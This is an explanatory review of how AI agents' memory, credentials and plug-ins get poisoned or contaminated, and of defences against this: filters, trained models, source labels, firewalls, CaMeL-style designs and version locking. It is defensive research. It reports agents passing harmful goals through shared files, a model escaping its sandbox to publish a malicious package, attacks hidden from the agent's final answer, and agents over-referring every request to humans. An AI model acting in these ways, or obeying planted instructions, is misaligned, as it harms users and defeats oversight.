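The benefit of shared memory also depends on the quality of what others contribute. When the researchers replaced human demonstrations with the agents' own recorded attempts, performance fell by 5.9 points with shared memory and by 1.5 without it. Nobody was trying to mislead the agents in this test, but ShareMem shares procedures, which Dash and colleagues consider the most dangerous kind of memory to poison because they directly govern what an agent does.

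A comparison supported keeping each user's preferences private. When agents could also see other users' preferences, some followed the wrong person's, even though each entry named its source and agents were instructed not to do this.

### Contamination without an attacker

Shared memory can cause errors even when no user is malicious. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, give an example from a hospital database. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. Another user, who means the calendar year, later asks the same question and gets a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

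The researchers wrote 34 such habits, each reasonable for the person who had it. They paired each habit with up to three later tasks that the agent could do correctly without it. Two sets of tasks used hospital records in a shared-memory setting that the MINJA researchers had also studied. A third set used a simulated Slack workspace. The agent ran on GPT-4o.

| Tasks | Answers changed by another user's habit | After cleaning |
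|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |
| Hospital records, eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Slack | 57% | 6% |

The last column shows the results when a language model rewrote each interaction before the agent saved it, to remove personal conventions and keep the general content. This worked well on Slack, where the memory held only conversation. The hospital agent, however, also saved the code it had written to answer each question. The rewriting removed the explanation of "last year" from the text, but the saved code could still count the past 12 months, and the agent reused it.

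These rates don't show how often contamination occurs in an office, because the researchers designed the habits to cause errors and chose related tasks, and because GPT-4o is an old model. But the rates provide a baseline for tests of attacks on shared memory. If a planted note changes 60% of later answers, a colleague's harmless habit might change just as many, though an attacker can choose which answers go wrong and how.

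Accidents also make attacks harder to notice. With the eICU records, 98% of the contaminated responses were wrong answers rather than visible failures. An investigator who found such an answer would have to work out whether someone had planted the note behind it or had written it imprecisely.

In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested whether a subtler influence spreads in the same way. An evaluator that preferred long answers selected examples for a memory store, which another agent then used. With an older DeepSeek model, the second agent's answers became longer. In the abstract, Liu calls this a critical vulnerability in current memory designs but does not mention that a newer DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no shift, although Claude had only one exploratory run. A preference for answers that cite authorities also did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The result is best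 read as a weakness of one older model, and it concerns style rather than planted falsehoods.

### One user's password in another user's session

A shared memory store may also contain passwords. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this risk in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. The researchers put 763 past logins into one store and had agents search it before each task. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five notes retrieved included someone else's login.

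The agents almost never used these logins. An agent running on a DeepSeek model used them in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 used them in none of 30 runs. Figures that measure only exposure, such as the number of malicious posts on Moltbook, therefore don't show how often agents act on planted content.

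So and colleagues then created a much harder case. They replaced the user's login for one app with another person's and presented it as the user's record. All seven models used the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs, and they changed the other person's account in up to 43%. In one run the agent bought earbuds with a stranger's saved card and passed all nine of AppWorld's checks, which tested whether the purchase was right but not who had paid for it. The agent was a confused deputy, as David C described the term, although no attacker was trying to mislead it.

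The case is artificial, and So and colleagues do not present it as an estimate of how often misuse happens. When each note named the login's owner in the same sentence, misuse fell from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. However, when the memory contained no wrong logins, adding the names led agents to complete three to five fewer tasks per model. Much of the misuse returned when the note wrongly named the current user as the owner, so the name has to come from the system's own record of who was logged in.

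### Spread between agents and the evidence from real use

Memory can also carry an attack from one agent to another. Lin and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation in which a harmful input spread through a population of up to one million agents as they chatted in random pairs. In another study they cite, agents with harmful goals saved those goals for a later agent to pursue. When the researchers switched off the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. Securing the memory tool may therefore not be enough if agents can write anywhere else that other agents read.

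The evidence on shared memory comes from lab experiments, and none of these studies reports an attack on a shared store in real use. ShareMem and the password study used simulated users. *No Attacker Needed* used real patients' hospital records, but the researchers wrote the habits that contaminated the memory.

Dash and colleagues refer to real incidents involving memory in Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock. But the Gemini and Bedrock cases were demonstrations by security researchers, and the Microsoft case appears to be the company's report on summary buttons that include a request to be remembered. All three concern what an assistant stores about an individual user.

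Attacks on shared stores would be much harder for outsiders to find than malicious skills. Anyone can download the skills on ClawHub and count the bad ones, but only the company that runs a memory store can inspect it. Even the company may struggle to find an attack. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers had paid more attention to saving and retrieving information than to controlling it or undoing its effects. It may also be that few companies pool their agents' memories yet, which would mean attackers have had few targets.

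## Filtering content, tracking its origin and limiting what it can trigger

Companies may never find a poisoned note by searching for it, so most defences try to act before the note does harm. Some filter out planted text before the agent reads it, or train the model to ignore it, but these work only if something in the text looks like an attack. Provenance records show where a skill or note came from, and limits on authority restrict what the agent can do, whatever it has read. Both can help even when nobody has recognised an attack.

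### Hidden text and injection classifiers

The simplest filter works out how a page would look on a screen and removes any text a human visitor would not see, so the agent and its user read the same page. It has to do this before converting the page to plain text, because plain text doesn't show which passages were invisible. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, warn that checks on text alone leave images unguarded. Removing hidden text also does nothing about content planted in a review or forum post that everyone can see.

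A classifier is a model that predicts whether a piece of text contains planted instructions. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier with 86 million parameters. *RAISED* (2026) describes a set-up in which the program sends every new tool result to the classifier. If the classifier labels the result safe, the agent receives it unchanged. Otherwise, the program replaces the whole result with a notice that data was omitted. If the classifier flags a long email because of one suspicious sentence, the agent therefore sees none of the email.

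False alarms are a serious problem for these classifiers, as they are for skill scanners. A 2025 comparison of nine open detectors, using email and table tasks from the BIPIA benchmark, concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect prompt injection. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) retested such detectors on AgentDojo, where agents use tools for office work, banking and travel. PIGuard gave its highest danger score to a routine message confirming a password change. At their default settings, the detectors wrongly flagged a fifth of harmless tool results.

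Detectors designed for agents, by contrast, let the password message through and caught most of AgentDojo's injections, but they missed most of BIPIA's. A good score on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence of how well a detector will work on a company's email.

A false-alarm rate of one in five compounds over a task, because an agent reads many tool results. If the alarms were independent, an agent that read ten harmless results would have an 89% chance of losing at least one. In practice, the alarms probably cluster on certain tools, so some tasks would fail almost every time and others rarely.

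### Models trained to ignore planted instructions

Developers can also train the agent's model to disregard instructions in outside content. This avoids the lost emails, since the model still reads everything. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested how well 13 leading models resisted such instructions. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and control of a computer. They had to get the agent to do something harmful without showing any sign of it in its final answer.

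They succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The participants were also trying hard, and a typical planted instruction on a website would probably succeed less often. But even at a rate of 0.5%, a text that reached 10,000 agents would succeed against about 50 of them.

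Filters and trained models do worse against attackers who adapt to them, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

Bhattarai and Vu argue that no amount of training can provide a guarantee. Their argument resembles David C's comparison with SQL injection, but they state it as a theorem. Because the attacker writes the text, any filter that judges text by its content must misjudge some possible text. A guarantee would require a trusted program outside the model to tag text according to how it arrived, and the tag would have to be out of the attacker's reach. Like David C's comparison, the theorem shows that failure is possible but not how likely it is.

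### Why filters have little to catch in a falsehood

A filter can look for commands addressed to the agent or false claims to speak for the agent's owner. The sentence "Version 4.2 is ready for use" contains neither and would be harmless if true, so a filter could flag it only with information about the software. That is why PromptArmor caught so few of the false statements and polite requests in the office-assistant tests by Torres and colleagues. Lin and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which plain false assertions got past content screening.

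Some defences compare sources instead of looking for suspicious wording. A-MemGuard, which Lin and colleagues also describe, retrieves several related memories, has the agent reason from each one separately and treats disagreement as a warning. RobustRAG has a model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. This limits how far a few false passages can change the result and gives a provable minimum answer quality for a given question.

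The proof holds only if the attacker controls no more than a set number of passages. That assumption may be reasonable for a company's own documents, but one person can run many accounts on an open forum. In the most persuasive MissClaw threads, every commenter agreed with the false claim, so a method that looks for disagreement would have found none.

### Signed skills and named publishers

A digital signature ties a skill to a publisher. The publisher's software combines the skill's files with a secret key to produce the signature, which is a short code. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those files. A registry or an agent can refuse a skill that fails this check.

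Molecule AI, a small platform vendor, plans such a system for plug-ins. Authors would sign their tool definitions, and the platform would refuse a connection if a definition had changed since the last verified session. The system is untested, and until it is ready the company advises users to check each plug-in's author and version themselves.

A signature shows who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since. Signing would not have stopped the fake Paperclip skills on skills.sh, because the attacker could have signed them with their own key under the same lookalike name. A registry would also have to check that the name belongs to the real company. Even that check would not help if someone took over an honest publisher's account, as probably happened with one account in the February attacks on ClawHub.

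### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked lock

Version locking guards against changes made to a skill after someone has reviewed it. The reviewer records a fingerprint of the exact files, and the agent installs only those files, even if the publisher later releases others. Later releases may come from a different person, because a skill's repository can be taken over. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* cites the firm's earlier research on 925 skills whose repositories had been open to takeover while 134,000 agents were using them.

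AIR's report, published on 17 September 2026, mainly describes a flaw in version locking itself. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the locked version of a plug-in but never checked that the installed files matched it. Someone who controlled a plug-in's repository could therefore have the agent install different code, without the user clicking on anything, while the record still showed the reviewed version.

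Four days later, Constantin (2026) reported in a news article also called *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw. Microsoft had not yet fixed it in Copilot, and Google was retiring the Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. The fix is a single comparison of the downloaded files with the record, which stops the installation if they differ.

AIR sells its own marketplace for plug-ins and says its customers were not affected, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger. But two of the four makers issued fixes, which is good evidence that the flaw was real. The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline had the flaw, but that doesn't mean anyone attacked them.

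Red Hat (2026), a software company that examined plug-ins for Claude Code in August, warned that updates came without a locked version or a fingerprint, so users who ran the installation again got whatever code the publisher was offering at that moment. But locking a plug-in's version delays repairs for honest mistakes until someone reviews the next version.

### How notes lose their source labels

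Memory systems should also track where information came from, and can do so by labelling each note with its source. The label is hard to keep when the system rewrites a conversation into short notes. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions living in Seattle and a third party who reports the same thing about the user. Both statements can end up as the note "The user lives in Seattle", though only the user's own statement should allow the agent to change an address in the user's profile.

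The researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversations like this. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it and in the other it came from a source with no right to authorise the later action. They had seven models write notes using seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory products. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, at least one note gave a claim more authority than its source allowed. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it saved none of the claims.

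The figure of 48 out of 49 sounds worse than the typical result. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority, ranging from 5.2% with GPT-5.5 to 30.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the rate was this low mainly because the models saved only 26% of the claims in their notes. About two-thirds of the saved claims lost the limits that their source should have imposed.

Better instructions cut the share of claims that gained authority from 55.8% to 9.9%. The researchers first required the models only to keep the claim, then also required the notes to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim. The models saved about as many claims under both sets of instructions.

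Ordinary code can also lose labels. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system whose merging step rebuilt each note's record from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped all others, including one that another team relied on. The developers now run an automatic test that fails if merging loses this information. Any company that depends on source labels could add such a test with little effort.

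### What agents do with a label

In the final test by Zhan and colleagues, labelling each note by its source cut the agent's rate of unauthorised actions from 16.9% to 0.0%. A model picked out the message that best supported each note, and ordinary code labelled the note according to who had written that message. The share of legitimate tasks the agent completed hardly changed (39.7% without labels, 40.0% with them). That share was low in both cases because it also counted tasks where the system had failed to save or find the information.

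Kwon got much poorer results from a simple "unverified" tag. When the memory product mem0 stored a false statement about someone's access rights, five models wrongly granted 72% of requests without the tag and between 28% and 52% with it. Kwon tested mostly older models. An "unverified" tag also leaves the agent to decide how to treat the note, whereas the labels in the other study marked which notes could authorise an action.

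In Kwon's access tests, a stronger warning not to trust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but the agents then referred every request to a human, even when the memory was correct. When the agents could also look up access rights in an official directory, the three models Kwon tested got every decision right without referring any to a human. The directory in this test was always correct, so the result depends on having a second source that the attacker cannot also poison.

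Source records also help with cleaning up after an attack, because they show which later notes came from a poisoned one. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which deleting harmful skills restored little of an agent's lost performance, but deleting both the skills and everything the agent had derived from them restored more. This wider deletion can remove too much, though. In a system called LinEra, forgetting 1% of the turns in a conversation erased 73.0% of the derived memories when each summary covered a whole session, and only 3.8% when it covered four turns. Shorter summaries therefore make it possible to remove a poisoned source while losing far fewer derived memories.

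### A firewall that stops notes from gaining authority

A program can also enforce the labels instead of leaving them to the model. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, propose a "non-amplification" firewall. Its principle is that rewriting a claim may preserve the information but must never raise its authority:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it

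The firewall ranks sources by authority. From lowest to highest, they are unknown sources, outside content, trusted tools, the user's history, claims the user has confirmed, and the system's own rules. Suppose a note says to install version 4.2 on Friday, and the user chose the day but the version number came from a forum. The day then has the user's authority, while the version number has only the forum's.

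The agent's platform records the labels, and the model that writes the notes cannot change them. Before the agent acts, ordinary code matches the details of the action, such as a file or an account, with the notes they came from. The code takes the least trusted of these notes and compares its trust level with the risk of the action. A note from outside content is enough for looking something up, but a purchase, a message or a password change needs the user's confirmation. Writing in a note that the user has confirmed the action has no effect, because the code reads only the platform's records.

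The table shows the results for 30 malicious and 12 legitimate cases that the researchers constructed, with notes written by the model Qwen2.5-14B.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Content filter | 20% | 50% |
| Authority check without source labels | 0% | 0% |
| Full firewall | 0% | 100% |

The content filter did worse on a larger set of 726 cases derived from recorded agent tasks, where 51.8% of attacks still succeeded. The firewall again let none through. The third row shows why both parts are necessary. Without a record of where a note came from, a check has to block everything.

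The firewall scored perfectly largely because of how the test was designed. The firewall checks whether an action has a recorded confirmation, and in the test every legitimate action had one and no malicious action did. The result shows that the rule works when the records are right, but it is little evidence of how often the firewall would interrupt a real user. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether people would tire of confirming actions.

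The firewall also depends on complete and accurate records. When the researchers removed 20% of the source labels, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 81% of the legitimate actions. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they labelled 10% of risky actions as less risky, 11.2% succeeded. They did not test the firewall on memory shared between users, or on a series of low-risk actions that together do serious harm.

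Even perfect origin labels do not show whether a claim is true. A user can be mistaken, a respected publisher can release faulty software, and an anonymous forum post can be right. Lin and colleagues note that giving less weight to untrusted sources can improve accuracy but also excludes good evidence from them. For example, a forum may well be the first place where anyone describes a new software fault.

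### Sandboxes, separate sessions and shared memory

An agent in a sandbox can use only the files, programs and websites that its owner has allowed. According to Red Hat, Claude Code's plug-ins ran outside a sandbox in August and had all of the user's permissions. In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) advises companies to run coding agents in sandboxes without long-lived access keys, and to let them install packages only from an approved list. The password-stealing programs on ClawHub could have taken little from an agent restricted in this way.

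A sandbox cannot protect anything the agent needs for its job, such as the mailbox of an agent that answers email. Its isolation can also fail. Trent recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which such a failure let a model reach the real internet during a security test. The model published a malicious package, and 15 real systems ran it.

OpenClaw has an option to do background reading in a separate session. This is effective only if the session also can't write to the user's memory; otherwise, its notes can still reach the user's conversation. Nobody seems to have measured how either restriction affects the MissClaw attacks.

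Access rules limit who can read a shared memory. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) puts these rules in the layer that manages memory, so that no agent can ignore them. Each note records its user, the agent that wrote it and whether other agents may see it. If the sharing setting is missing or unreadable, the note stays private. In 450 trials, no private note reached an agent that should not have seen it. The system still has to identify whose request it is handling, and an early version mixed up different users' data when it used the agent's identity in place of the user's.

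The strictest rule is to give each user a separate store. So and colleagues compared 54 ways of writing and searching the notes in their shared store of logins. Across these methods, between 28.9% and 99.6% of the apps a task required had another user's login among the retrieved notes. Only separate stores removed this exposure entirely, but they also prevent agents from benefiting from one another's experience, a benefit the ShareMem tests measured.

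Companies can keep some of that benefit by checking a note when it moves from a private store to a shared one, as MAPLE-Guard, a system described in Lin and colleagues' survey, does. Access rules alone cannot provide this check. Lum and Zhang state that their rules control who sees a note but don't check whether its content is sound, so a poisoned note that someone has marked as shared would reach every agent with access.

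### Human approval

Asking the user to approve an action works best when the action is rare and the user can judge it. People can easily see that they never meant to send money to a stranger, but they are much less likely to know whether a version number is safe. Someone who approves dozens of routine steps a day may also stop reading the requests.

The request should also show the program's record of the action and its source, not the agent's description of them. In the competition described by He and Zharmagambetov, thousands of successful attacks left no sign in the agent's final answer, so an agent's own summary is weak evidence of what it did. With a source label, the program could show that a version number came from a public forum, which gives the user a reason to check it.

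### Designs in which outside text cannot choose actions

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts what it can influence. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, apply it to agents. Lin and colleagues describe both as separating data from control, which limits how much untrusted content can influence the agent's choice of tools.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al.) introduces CaMeL, a system that splits an agent's work between two models. If a user asks the agent to send the meeting notes to the address in Dana's last email, the first model receives only this request and writes a plan: find the email, extract the address, send the notes. The second model reads the email and extracts the address, but has no tools. Ordinary code carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before sending anything. An instruction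 in Dana's email to delete files has no effect, because nothing in the email can add a step to the plan.

A false address in the email could still redirect the notes unless a rule prevents it, for example by allowing only colleagues' addresses. FIDES also relies on such rules. It labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and checks the labels before a tool runs.

This protection reduces what the agent can do. On AgentDojo, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one. The design is poorly suited to requests where outside content is supposed to determine the actions. For example, an agent cannot plan how to work through a to-do list or follow a project's installation guide before reading it.

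Later proposals keep the same separation in other forms. In the design by Bhattarai and Vu, the model can only propose actions from a fixed list, and ordinary code allows or blocks each one based on who is asking and what labels the data has. Planted text cannot change this decision, however persuasive it is. But Bhattarai and Vu guarantee only that the system blocks forbidden actions and forbidden transfers of data. The model may still make unsafe suggestions, and a user who is allowed to send emails can still send a harmful one.

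Test results favour these designs over filters. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences of various kinds against attacks adapted to them and found that some still gave protection, especially those that restrict the system around the model. This evidence is far from final. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* notes that most such designs have been tested on fixed sets of attacks, as filters were before their weaknesses became clear.

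### One forum claim, from reading to installation

A hypothetical forum post claims that version 4.2 of a login program is ready for use. The version is genuine but has a known security hole. An agent reads the post during a heartbeat, and the agent's platform labels the post "public, unverified".

The agent saves a note that version 4.2 is ready. If the memory system copies the claim's origin label to the note, the note stays marked as a forum claim. If the system later merges the note with the user's own plans for the login program and drops the label, nothing distinguishes the claim from the user's decisions.

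**Recall.** A week later, the user asks which version to install. The firewall lets the agent use the note because answering a question is a low-risk action. A careful agent would use the label to warn the user that the recommendation comes from an unverified forum post, or would look for a second source, but a less careful one would recommend 4.2 without doing either.

If the user asks the agent to install whichever version is best, the number 4.2 comes only from the forum, so the firewall stops and asks for confirmation. But if the agent has already recommended 4.2 and the user replies, "Install 4.2", the number now comes from the user, so the firewall allows the installation. No rule about the origin of notes can detect that the user trusted the agent and repeated its bad advice.

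| Defence | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter or trained model | Any hidden command in the post | The false claim |
| Separate background session | The thread appearing in the user's conversation | A note saved from the thread |
| Source label | The claim passing as the user's own knowledge | Bad advice, if the agent or user ignores the label |
| Separate memory for each user | The note reaching colleagues' agents | The note in this user's memory |
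| Non-amplification firewall or CaMeL-style rules | An installation based only on the forum claim | An installation that the user requests or confirms |
| Signature and verified version | A tampered copy of 4.2 | The genuine but faulty 4.2 |
| Sandbox | Damage to other files during installation | The security hole, once the program is in service |
| Check against public security advisories | A version with a known hole | A hole that nobody has reported |

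Only the last defence tests whether the claim is true, and a company can apply it to every installation even if it is unaware of an attack. It works because software versions have public advisories, but there may be no comparable record for a recommendation about which bank or supplier to use.

### Official guidance and who is responsible

The NCSC advises relying mainly on ordinary code. Similarly, the 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that designers assume prompt injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, lists poisoning an agent's memory as a technique, which gives companies a common name to use when reporting cases.

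According to Trent, the Agentic Skills Top 10 from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks malicious skills and compromised supply chains as critical risks, and also covers skills with too many permissions, weak isolation and untrusted outside instructions. Following this guidance is voluntary, and it does not establish who has to act when a registry, an agent maker and a user could each have prevented an attack.

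Registries are best placed to verify publishers and remove malicious skills, since they receive every upload and can act for all users. But AIR points out that no marketplace could fully fix Plugin4Shell, because the agent itself has to compare the files it installs with the locked version. Similarly, only the program that fetches a forum post can reliably record that it came from a forum.

Agent makers have the greatest responsibility because they control the checks on installed code, the labels on saved notes, the rules about which actions need approval, and the default settings, which most people never change. It is hard to justify expecting each user to find and turn on separate sessions for background reading.

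Companies that use agents decide which accounts and files those agents can reach, and have some control over add-ons. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reported in November 2026 that administrators can now require Copilot's skills and other extensions to come through plug-ins. This blocks less controlled ways of adding them, but makes it more important that Copilot verifies the plug-ins it installs.

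Individual users can install updates, give an agent fewer permissions and check important advice before acting on it. But they cannot verify a version that the agent never compared with its record, or judge the source of an unlabeled note.
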